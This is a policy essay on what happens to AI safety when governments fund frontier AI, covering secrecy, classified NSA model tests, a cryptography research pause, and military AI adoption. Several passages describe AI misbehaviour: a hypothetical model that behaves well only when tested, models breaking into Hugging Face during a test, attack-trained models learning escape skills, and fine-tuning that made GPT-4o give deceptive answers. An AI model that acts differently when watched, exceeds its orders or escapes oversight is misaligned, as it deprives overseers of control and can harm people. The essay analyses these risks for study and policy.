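Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in the 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that talk of a race to superintelligence went well beyond the evidence that China was in one. Rendall and colleagues also find that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. China's large "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this view. Sheehan notes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the plan doesn't cite AGI as the driver of change and focuses on using roughly today's AI across the economy. The analyst Julian Gewirtz has asked whether the plan could be a smokescreen. Sheehan accepts that a hidden AGI programme is possible, but points out that the plan would itself use up scarce money, chips and talent.

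By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* says that the same plan turned AGI-linked targets into national benchmarks, and that the central government treats frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as two halves of one strategy. Its stronger evidence is local, since the city of Beijing and several provinces had been building AGI into their own initiatives since 2020. At the national level, Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan, published in March 2026, the first consequential policy document to mention AGI. But contributors to the forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* disagree about whether the Chinese phrase means AGI, and one observes that it takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

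China's main public effort therefore seems to be adopting AI, though its interest in AGI is growing. American leaders who think they are racing China to superintelligence may mostly be racing each other's companies. That could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to share the American view of the stakes, and loud American talk of winning everything could help persuade them.

China also lacks the computing power for a sprint. It has plenty of cheap energy, but Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

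A comparison of two sites can't measure two countries, because Chinese developers also use other sites and American-designed chips. A lead in computing power also isn't the same as a lead in capability. Anthropic claimed only that the American lead in May 2026 was "at least several months", and it blames this small margin on loopholes in the export controls and on Chinese labs training on the outputs of American models. The American lead in chips could leave room for a great deal of caution, but the race looks much closer when measured by the models' capabilities. Theft of model weights could also eliminate the lead in capability within a day.

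### What changes when the racers are states

Enmity is probably much higher between states than between companies. When a company loses to a rival, its engineers can join the winner, and many of its investors already own shares in both. A government that loses to a hostile power may fear for its independence. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. When the rivals are highly hostile, it may use the technology while still behind.

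A race between two governments would also have fewer entrants than one among half a dozen labs. This should reduce the danger, because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams tend to increase it. The benefit depends on each government directing a single effort. If American labs took state money and kept competing with each other, they would face all their old rivals and a more hostile new one.

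A state also has more to lose from a disaster than a company, which can lose no more than it is worth. On Roussel and colleagues' numbers, this should push governments towards a pause. But they acknowledge that they treat each country as a single rational actor. A president facing an election every four years may prefer a visible lead now to avoiding a possible catastrophe later.

States also have options that the basic models leave out. In those models, racers can only trade safety against speed. A government can also sabotage a rival's data centre or cut off its supply of chips. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, more likely to end in war. Governments can also sign treaties, whereas competing companies might break antitrust law by making similar agreements.

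Finally, states and companies earn different rewards before AGI arrives. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let two countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Mutual caution is easier to sustain if it earns more during that period than accelerating alone, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. A commercial lab's earnings in this period are mainly sales, and releasing a model early often increases them. If government funding replaced sales, that reason to hurry would disappear, but the government would have less to gain from patience and would care more about winning the race. With an enmity near 1, it could easily hurry more than the company did.

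## What happens to safety when AI research becomes secret?

A government that pays for frontier AI because it fears a rival will want to keep the results from that rival. Commercial labs keep secrets too, but they publish some of their work, and their researchers can take what they know to a competitor. Classification would make disclosing the research punishable by prison and limit who inside the programme may learn about its faults.

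### How private research becomes secret

In the United States, private research usually becomes secret through a government contract. Executive Order 13526, which has set the rules for classification since 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns, controls or commissioned it. Discoveries that a company makes for itself with investors' money therefore fall outside the order. A company that takes on classified work receives a written guide to what is secret, and its staff need clearances. If the government paid for most of a lab's research, officials could classify nearly all of it without any new law. The order exempts basic research that has no clear relation to national security, but officials who funded AI for its military value could easily argue that the research has such a relation.

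The rule for nuclear weapons is stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone, so lawyers call it "born secret". In 1979 the government used the act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule violates free speech. The act would arguably cover a bomb design that an AI model produced, but it doesn't cover methods for building the model. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI research born secret, and a court challenge would almost certainly follow.

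The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office forbid inventors from disclosing the contents of their patent applications. Violators face up to two years in prison. Nearly 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in 2020. In 1978 the NSA obtained one against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, but backed down after protests. A lab can avoid the act by not applying for a patent. Frontier labs already keep many of their training methods as trade secrets, so the act would cover little of their important research.

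Under export controls, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends listed technology abroad or shows it to a foreign employee inside the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list. That May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A later administration could bring back a similar rule without Congress. Export controls mostly exempt published information, so they can force a lab to restrict access to its weights but can't easily stop it from publishing a paper.

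Finally, officials can make informal requests. In 1981 a panel convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. An informal request needs no statute and creates no order that a company could challenge in court. Labs that want government contracts or export licences have good reasons to agree. Contracts and requests are the two routes that most clearly apply to frontier labs in 2026, and the government used requests twice that year.

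### Classified tests of commercial models

The executive order of June 2, 2026 created the classified tests of models' cyber abilities. It gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the tests and set a threshold, and lets the NSA's director decide which models cross it. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that this puts an intelligence agency in the lead rather than a civilian body such as the government's standards institute.

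Developers take part voluntarily. They can give the government up to 30 days' early access to a model, ask whether a model still under development is covered, and help choose the trusted partners who get access next to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The early-access period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), but the White House dropped that draft after companies complained of overregulation.

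Secrecy then spread beyond what the order required. The order classifies the tests but not the framework that explains how developers take part. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in August and that the companies that came to discuss it agreed to its terms. The White House did not release it to the public. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

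Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some leaked details: the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This omission is odd if the worry is misuse, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release.

There are sound reasons to keep the tests secret. Public questions could end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, and they might give attackers ideas. But secret criteria also avoid the public comment that federal standards usually go through, as Ropes & Gray notes, and developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch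 a mistake.

The tests may also miss many dangers. A model that deceives its developers well but hacks poorly could pass a test of cyber skill. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), a collection of comments from a Washington think tank, Theo Bearman argues that the threshold should cover biological and nuclear dangers and AI that does AI research, as well as hacking. Joe O'Brien wants the NSA to include models that companies never intend to release.

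In practice the arrangement may be stricter than its text. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In the Axios column *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that by December the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He likens the process to a secret regulatory regime and broadly approves of it. If he is right, officials with no stake in sales are now stopping models that look dangerous, which rarely happened under commercial pressure. But the public can't find out what was wrong with those models, and a rival developer might be about to make the same mistake.

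### The cryptography pause

Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and much else on the internet. It relies on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. VandeHei reports that from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

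On December 3, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters then reported that Google had paused too, and one Reuters source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October (Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*).

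In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not mention a pause.

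It does cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued a day earlier against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about disclosing a discovery but opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts give them less reason to trust it. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematics inside one country or a handful of labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard in her field.

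History suggests that secrecy does not stop others from making the same discovery. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals-intelligence agency, secretly invented what became the internet's best-known encryption method in 1973. Three academics in Massachusetts found it independently in 1977. In 2026, two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third discoverer, perhaps in China, may not be far behind. A source in a Geo News story cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

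The case for the pause is stronger if China is more likely to steal the results than to find them itself. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared such a theft. If theft is the likelier route, each American discovery brings a Chinese attack closer, and a few months' delay gives defenders time to change their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and many banks and hospitals will surely take longer.

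On December 2 the government urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption without explaining the new attacks. Google and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, sped up their plans in response. This is a sensible way to handle a dangerous secret, because people can install the fix without learning how the attacks work. But Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that conflicting official warnings rattled markets that week.

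Harsher restrictions may follow. According to Geo News, the NSA is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold security clearances to do sensitive cryptography research, and to show the agency any significant code-breaking result first. It isn't clear whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Export controls look like the only plausible existing legal basis for restricting research that the companies paid for themselves. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that the government is right to make such decisions about encryption, which he called "a little bit of special case". A state-funded programme could apply the same restrictions to all its research.

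### How secrecy causes accidents

Secret programmes divide knowledge so that one spy or careless employee can't reveal everything. As a result, the people handling a dangerous technology may not know what makes it dangerous. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, later described visiting the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the workers did not know what they were making. Some were storing uranium in quantities that could have started a chain reaction. Feynman got permission to explain the physics to the plant's engineers, who then redesigned their procedures.

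The operators at Chernobyl got no such explanation. In their type of reactor, the Soviet RBMK, control rods slowed the reaction by absorbing neutrons. But each rod had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod came down, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water also absorbs neutrons, so the reaction there sped up for a few seconds. Engineers found the effect in 1983 while testing a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. The designers told the other plants that they would limit how many rods operators could withdraw, but they never did.

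During a badly run test on April 26, 1986, the Chernobyl operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, all the rods moved in together, and the reactor exploded within seconds. The operators had broken rules, but nobody had taught them that the shutdown system could cause a power surge. In 1986 the International Atomic Energy Agency relied on what Soviet officials told it and mainly blamed the operators. Its revised account, *INSAG-7* (1992), put far more weight on the reactor's design.

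An AI programme could divide knowledge in much the same way. Suppose one team discovers that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, and officials classify the finding because it reveals how the model was trained. A second team, not cleared to see this finding, then gives the model control of a computer network because it did well on tests.

Secrecy also means fewer reviewers, so a known fault can go unfixed for years if the people in charge don't want to pay for the repair. Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear weapon accidents, *Command and Control* (2013), describes a bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In 1974 Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the weapons' safety devices,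 urged the government to refit or retire older weapons that a crash or fire might set off. The armed forces preferred to spend the money on new weapons, and some of the old ones stayed on bombers ready for take-off.

That changed in 1990, when the press and Congress took up the issue. In June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed one type of missile from those bombers, and in December a panel of three physicists with security clearances recommended a broad overhaul. The engineers inside had been right for 16 years but couldn't take their case to the public. No American weapon has caused an accidental nuclear explosion, so the safety devices worked, although they barely prevented one at Goldsboro.

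Lessons also spread poorly between secret organisations. In 1975, a power surge damaged the fuel in an RBMK reactor near Leningrad, but staff at other plants learned little about this early warning. Schlosser found something similar in the American nuclear weapons programme. The Pentagon's public list had 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, while a classified Sandia study counted at least 1,200 weapons involved in significant incidents by 1968. Many of these incidents were minor, but minor incidents let people learn about dangers with the least harm.

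AI developers have learned a fair amount from each other's failures. When OpenAI explained how users' ratings had helped make ChatGPT too flattering, every other lab could check its own training for the same fault. A classified lab could report such a fault only to people with clearances, and perhaps only to those in its own country. If its models broke into an outside company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the lab might not be allowed to tell the company who was responsible.

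People can also use secrecy to hide their failures. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. People kept falling ill for about six weeks, so an honest warning and early antibiotics might have saved some of them. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid their notes and tissue samples. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

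The cause of the leak is less certain. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet bioweapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter without recording it in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery with no filter in place, though he had heard this second-hand. If this is true, a trivial lapse killed dozens of people, and laboratories elsewhere could have learned from it. Besides protecting careers, Soviet leaders were hiding work that violated a treaty they had signed.

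Democracies can also keep safety failures secret. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to show its accident report even to the judge, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted its claim that disclosure could harm national security. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed very little about the equipment. A later court found no fraud. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide errors or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can't easily enforce that rule when they don't know what the information is. Insiders with a clearance may know, but the law limits whom they can tell.

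### Is secrecy really to blame?

Open industries make some of the same mistakes. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a commercial nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the problem and cut off emergency cooling water. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer recommended warning other plants, but the company never sent the warning, even though nothing about the incident was classified. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

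After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission published the causes within seven months, and American plant owners set up an institute to share reports of faults and inspect each other's plants. The Soviet Union learned few of these lessons before Chernobyl, and the outside world waited six years after that accident for an accurate account.

The Soviet cases also exaggerate the effect of classification, since the country had no free press or independent courts. The American cases are milder, and they are a better guide to a state-funded AI programme in the United States. In those cases, secrecy delayed repairs by many years and hid responsibility for deaths, but it did not lead to a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. It seems that secrecy prolongs ordinary organisational failures, and that the harm depends on how dangerous the technology becomes in the meantime. Frontier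 models change a great deal within a year, so a delay of 16 years, or even two, would be much more serious for AI than it was for bombs.

### What secrecy protects

Model weights are the best candidate for strict secrecy. Stealing them wipes out a careful developer's lead and lets the thief retrain the model to remove its safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and described five levels of security. The top level should stop most attacks by the most capable states. They judged that no lab could yet reach it, and that labs would need help from national security agencies to do so. A government funder could help by providing guarded sites, staff vetting and intelligence about who is trying to get in.

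Even very strict secrecy can fail. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, passed detailed designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of an American bomb in 1949. But imperfect security still makes theft harder, and model weights are unusually easy to separate from a lab's other information. A lab can secure the weights and still publish how the model behaved in tests, what went wrong in training and how the lab fixed it. The risk of theft is therefore a strong reason to secure the weights, but it does little to justify classifying safety research.

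Dangerous methods are harder to deal with because describing the danger can reveal the method. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists tested impure graphite, got a worse result and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much withholding the paper slowed them down, since cost also influenced their choice, but it probably helped and did no obvious harm to safety.

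An AI lab that found a reliable way for a model to design a pathogen would have equally good reason to keep the method secret. It could still warn other labs that models had reached this level, so that they could test their own. The December encryption warning was similar, but it relied on a replacement being available to install. A new pathogen may have no vaccine, so a public warning would offer less protection and may help attackers work out where to look.

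### Why the US Navy's reactors did better

The strongest evidence that a closed organisation can be safe comes from the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which Admiral Hyman Rickover led for more than three decades. Its reactor designs are secret, and by its own count it has operated for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, and attributes neither loss to a reactor accident. But *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down during the emergency, which would have left the crew without the power to drive the submarine to the surface.

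The Soviet navy used similar technology in at least as much secrecy and had a far worse safety record, so secrecy can't explain the difference between the two navies. A cooling failure aboard the submarine *K-19* in 1961 exposed the crew to radiation, and eight men died within weeks. In 1985 a reactor exploded during refuelling at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, and killed ten people.

This was largely because Rickover's programme made it hard for anyone to remain ignorant of a fault or escape responsibility for it. One office was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal. Officers, unlike the workers at Oak Ridge, had to understand the physics of the plant they ran. Ships reported even small deviations, and headquarters passed the lessons on to other crews. The programme's representatives in the shipyards reported directly to headquarters, so a local manager couldn't easily hide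 bad news to meet a deadline. The programme also submitted its reactor designs to civilian nuclear safety experts, an early version of review by outsiders with clearances.

The director had unusual independence as well. Rules adopted when Rickover left in 1982, which Congress later made permanent, gave the director an eight-year term and posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department. An admiral who wanted a submarine at sea could not simply overrule the office responsible for its reactor. NASA was a far more open agency, but after it lost the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, the accident board cited the Navy's reactor and submarine safety programmes as examples to follow.

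A state-funded AI programme could copy most of these arrangements, but it would lack some of the conditions that made them work. The Navy chose one main type of reactor early and refined it for decades. Its engineers understood the physics well, and they could write down what safe operation meant and check each ship against it. Nobody can yet write such a specification for a frontier model, and developers replace their models within months. Labs found many of the faults they have fixed because millions of people used the models in ways the developers had not expected. A secret programme would have to find those faults with a small staff.

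Rickover also had time to test. The Navy ran a full prototype of its first submarine reactor on land in Idaho before the *Nautilus* went to sea in 1955, even though the United States was competing with the Soviet Union. A government that believed a few months' lead in AI would decide the balance of power would be much less willing to wait for a test like that.

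## How do military aims change what AI systems are built to do?

Militaries want much of what any large employer wants from AI. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The department also runs GenAI.mil, which offers commercial frontier models to about 3 million staff. An army clerk drafting letters needs the same accurate, polite model as a clerk at an insurance company. But militaries also have needs that few commercial customers share, and a lab that depended on military funding would have to build for them.

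### What a military asks for

Most companies want AI to find weaknesses in their own software so they can fix them, but cyber forces also want to break into other people's networks and stay there unnoticed. Anthropic's models may already have helped with such work. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* describes an internal Pentagon memo that hinted at their use in cyber warfare, missile defence and nuclear weapons.

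A model trained for cyberattacks practises getting past security, moving between machines and avoiding detection, which are the skills it would need to escape its developers. It's also harder to supervise. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, their presence on the open internet was itself a sign that something had gone wrong. An attack model is supposed to be on someone else's network, so its operators need subtler signs that it has exceeded its orders.

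Attackers also have a reason to leave weaknesses unfixed. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for years, until someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw. In 2017 other hackers used that tool in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Military programmers can be very careful, though. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges. It also spread to computers around the world but did little harm to them, because its makers had limited its attack to one arrangement of industrial equipment and given it an expiry date.

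Targeting software searches images, intercepted messages and other data for things to attack. It could save civilians by flagging a hospital that a tired analyst would miss. It can also suggest targets faster than people can check them, and people may stop checking. Defense One (2026) reported Wharton business school research finding that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on them even when they knew the model was wrong. In a confrontation between nuclear powers, an unchecked error could start a chain of retaliation.

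Armies also need systems that work when an enemy jams their communications. The Pentagon therefore wants computing power on vehicles, aircraft and remote bases (the "edge") as well as in data centres. A drone that has lost contact can't receive an order to stop, even if the two sides have agreed to a ceasefire. An enemy who captures it may also get its model weights. Loss of control on a large scale is less likely, because a small model with no network connection can't spread, and the drone eventually runs out of fuel. Governments addressed a similar problem in a 1907 treaty, which requires torpedoes to become harmless if they miss, and drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them.

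Commercial models refuse many requests that are normal in a war, such as questions about explosives or nerve agents. Poisoned soldiers could die while a medic tries to persuade a model to help. But a model that rarely refuses is also more useful to anyone who steals it, and more likely to follow an unlawful order. Training away refusals may have side effects too. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o to give users insecure computer code without warning them. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. A lab that trains a model to help with attacks might therefore avoid some of the damage by making the lawful purpose clear in the training examples.

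### The strategy of January 9, 2026

Militaries also want new technology before their enemies have it. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. Its projects include AI agents that help manage battles, from planning to execution, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Project leaders must report monthly on how fast they deploy AI, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose resources.

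Under the U.S. Department of Defense's AI strategy, a primary criterion in future purchases will be whether a vendor can get its latest model running in the department within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) compares this deadline with the 18 months GPT-4 took to reach a top-secret cloud cut off from the internet.

Moving faster can improve safety, since newer models often fix older models' faults. A month of public use would also expose some problems before soldiers encountered them. ChatGPT's users, for example, noticed within two days that GPT-4o had become excessively flattering. But the public doesn't test whether a model can tell a tank from a school bus in a blurred satellite image. If the military spent 20 business days on its own tests, as the European code of practice suggests for most serious risks, it would have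 about two days of that month left to install the model.

A new Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The "blockers" it is meant to remove include slow contracting, restrictions on data sharing, and testing and certification, according to Holland & Knight. Hegseth said in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". Some of them surely deserve to go, such as a security review that repeats an earlier one. However, the Pentagon set most of its AI rules itself, including the ethical principles it adopted in 2020, so the board's power could extend to nearly all of them.

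According to the strategy's best-known sentence, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Intelligibberish's blog post *The Pentagon Knows Its AI Can't Be Trusted. It's Deploying Anyway* (2026) takes this to mean that speed matters more than knowing whether AI systems will do what they are told. This reading uses the usual technical meaning of alignment, but the context allows another. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the preceding sentences, in which Hegseth calls military AI a race and tells commanders to measure how quickly they learn and adopt new tools. He could be using alignment as managers often do, and telling commanders to go ahead before every office, plan and policy agrees.

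If Hegseth meant bureaucratic alignment, his sentence is ordinary advice to a slow organisation, though some of the offices that have to agree are there to check safety. If he meant technical alignment, the advice is sensible for some systems and reckless for others. An assistant that formats memos does little damage if it is imperfectly aligned, and waiting for perfection would mean never using it. But an imperfectly aligned agent that manages a battle could attack the wrong people, so getting it first would be no advantage. Hegseth's comparison also treats speed and alignment as competing goals, even though a commander needs a weapon to follow orders at least as much as a company needs a chatbot to.

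### The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026

President Trump's later instructions take control of AI systems more seriously. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden-era memorandum and rests on four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from several suppliers, and build their own where those won't do.
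- **Assurance:** they must make sure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.
- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, and agencies may not use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers call alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct it when necessary, so a system that people have lost control of would fail the requirement. Unlike Hegseth's sentence, the assurance pillar doesn't say that agencies may trade these qualities for speed.

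The memorandum doesn't say how much steerability is enough. No developer can yet show that a frontier model will pursue the right objectives in every situation, so agencies must either apply a lower standard or buy nothing. The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard testing methods. It also calls for research on steerability and controllability, and for a range where agencies can test AI, but both depend on funding from Congress.

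Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, criticizes the memorandum for paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Both criticisms fit the adoption pillar better than the assurance pillar, and the effect on safety will depend on which pillar officials enforce.

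The assurance pillar also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that soldiers depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has good reason to want this, because a company in a contract dispute could cut off a system during a battle, and so could an enemy who hacked the company.

But the vendor usually understands a model better than its customers do. OpenAI could begin withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it controlled the servers. If Anthropic found that a model it had already delivered to the military behaved dangerously, it might have to persuade an official before changing it. The clause still lets the government switch the system off, and the definition of controllability implies that it must be able to. So the government needs people who understand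 the model well enough to know when to shut it down, and the vendor needs a quick way to warn them.

### Has the rule on autonomous weapons changed?

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. It dates from 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve each attack. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case.

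NSPM-11 ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and to review it every year after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned in June that the update could radically change the American approach. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. A 2023 law requires the department to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does.

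Even the 2023 version of the directive leaves out much of what a frontier lab would build for the military. It exempts cyber weapons, and it doesn't treat software that only recommends targets as a weapon. An AI agent that breaks into a power station's computers therefore would not have to pass the reviews required for a small armed drone.

### The record so far

The Pentagon has been short of people to oversee its AI work. As of February 2026, its responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Another summary, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), reports that the council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. Officials from four parts of the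 department told GAO that they had run into problems during that period that the council could have helped with.

The military services have their own staff for this work, so some checking may have continued while the posts were empty. The department has accepted GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and define the council's role. It created the concept of "Responsible AI" to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, in line with its 2020 ethical principles, but the January strategy describes the concept differently. According to GAO, the strategy clarified that Responsible AI is to use models free of usage restrictions that may limit lawful military applications. That demand led to the dispute over "any lawful use" of Claude. In August 2025 the department also placed its AI office, which oversees responsible AI, under the authority of the under secretary for research and engineering. The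 team that removes barriers works for the same under secretary, so an official who wants to stop a hasty deployment has to appeal to the person in charge of speeding it up.

The US military used AI heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in early 2026. In the first 24 hours, targeting software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, according to a Washington Post report cited by Air Force Times. One strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them girls.

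The evidence so far suggests that AI was not to blame for the deadly strike on an Iranian school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing who blame human error. CNN reported preliminary findings that the coordinates came from old intelligence that still listed the school as a military site. Admiral Brad Cooper insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle News' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. But at a rate of 1,000 targets a day, officers may have time only to approve strikes, not to check the information behind them.

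The war also tested whether the government could stop using a model. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reports, citing two sources, that forces used Claude in the attack on Iran despite a government-wide ban that the administration had just announced. The Pentagon then allowed six months to remove it. Nobody claimed that Claude had gone out of control, and commanders may have preferred to keep a useful tool. Still, a military that has built a model into its operations may find it very hard to switch the model off when it most needs to.

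That spring an AI error nearly led to a clash with China, as CNN first reported on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). During the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated through the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what four people told CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about information linked to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to write up the answer as a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other.

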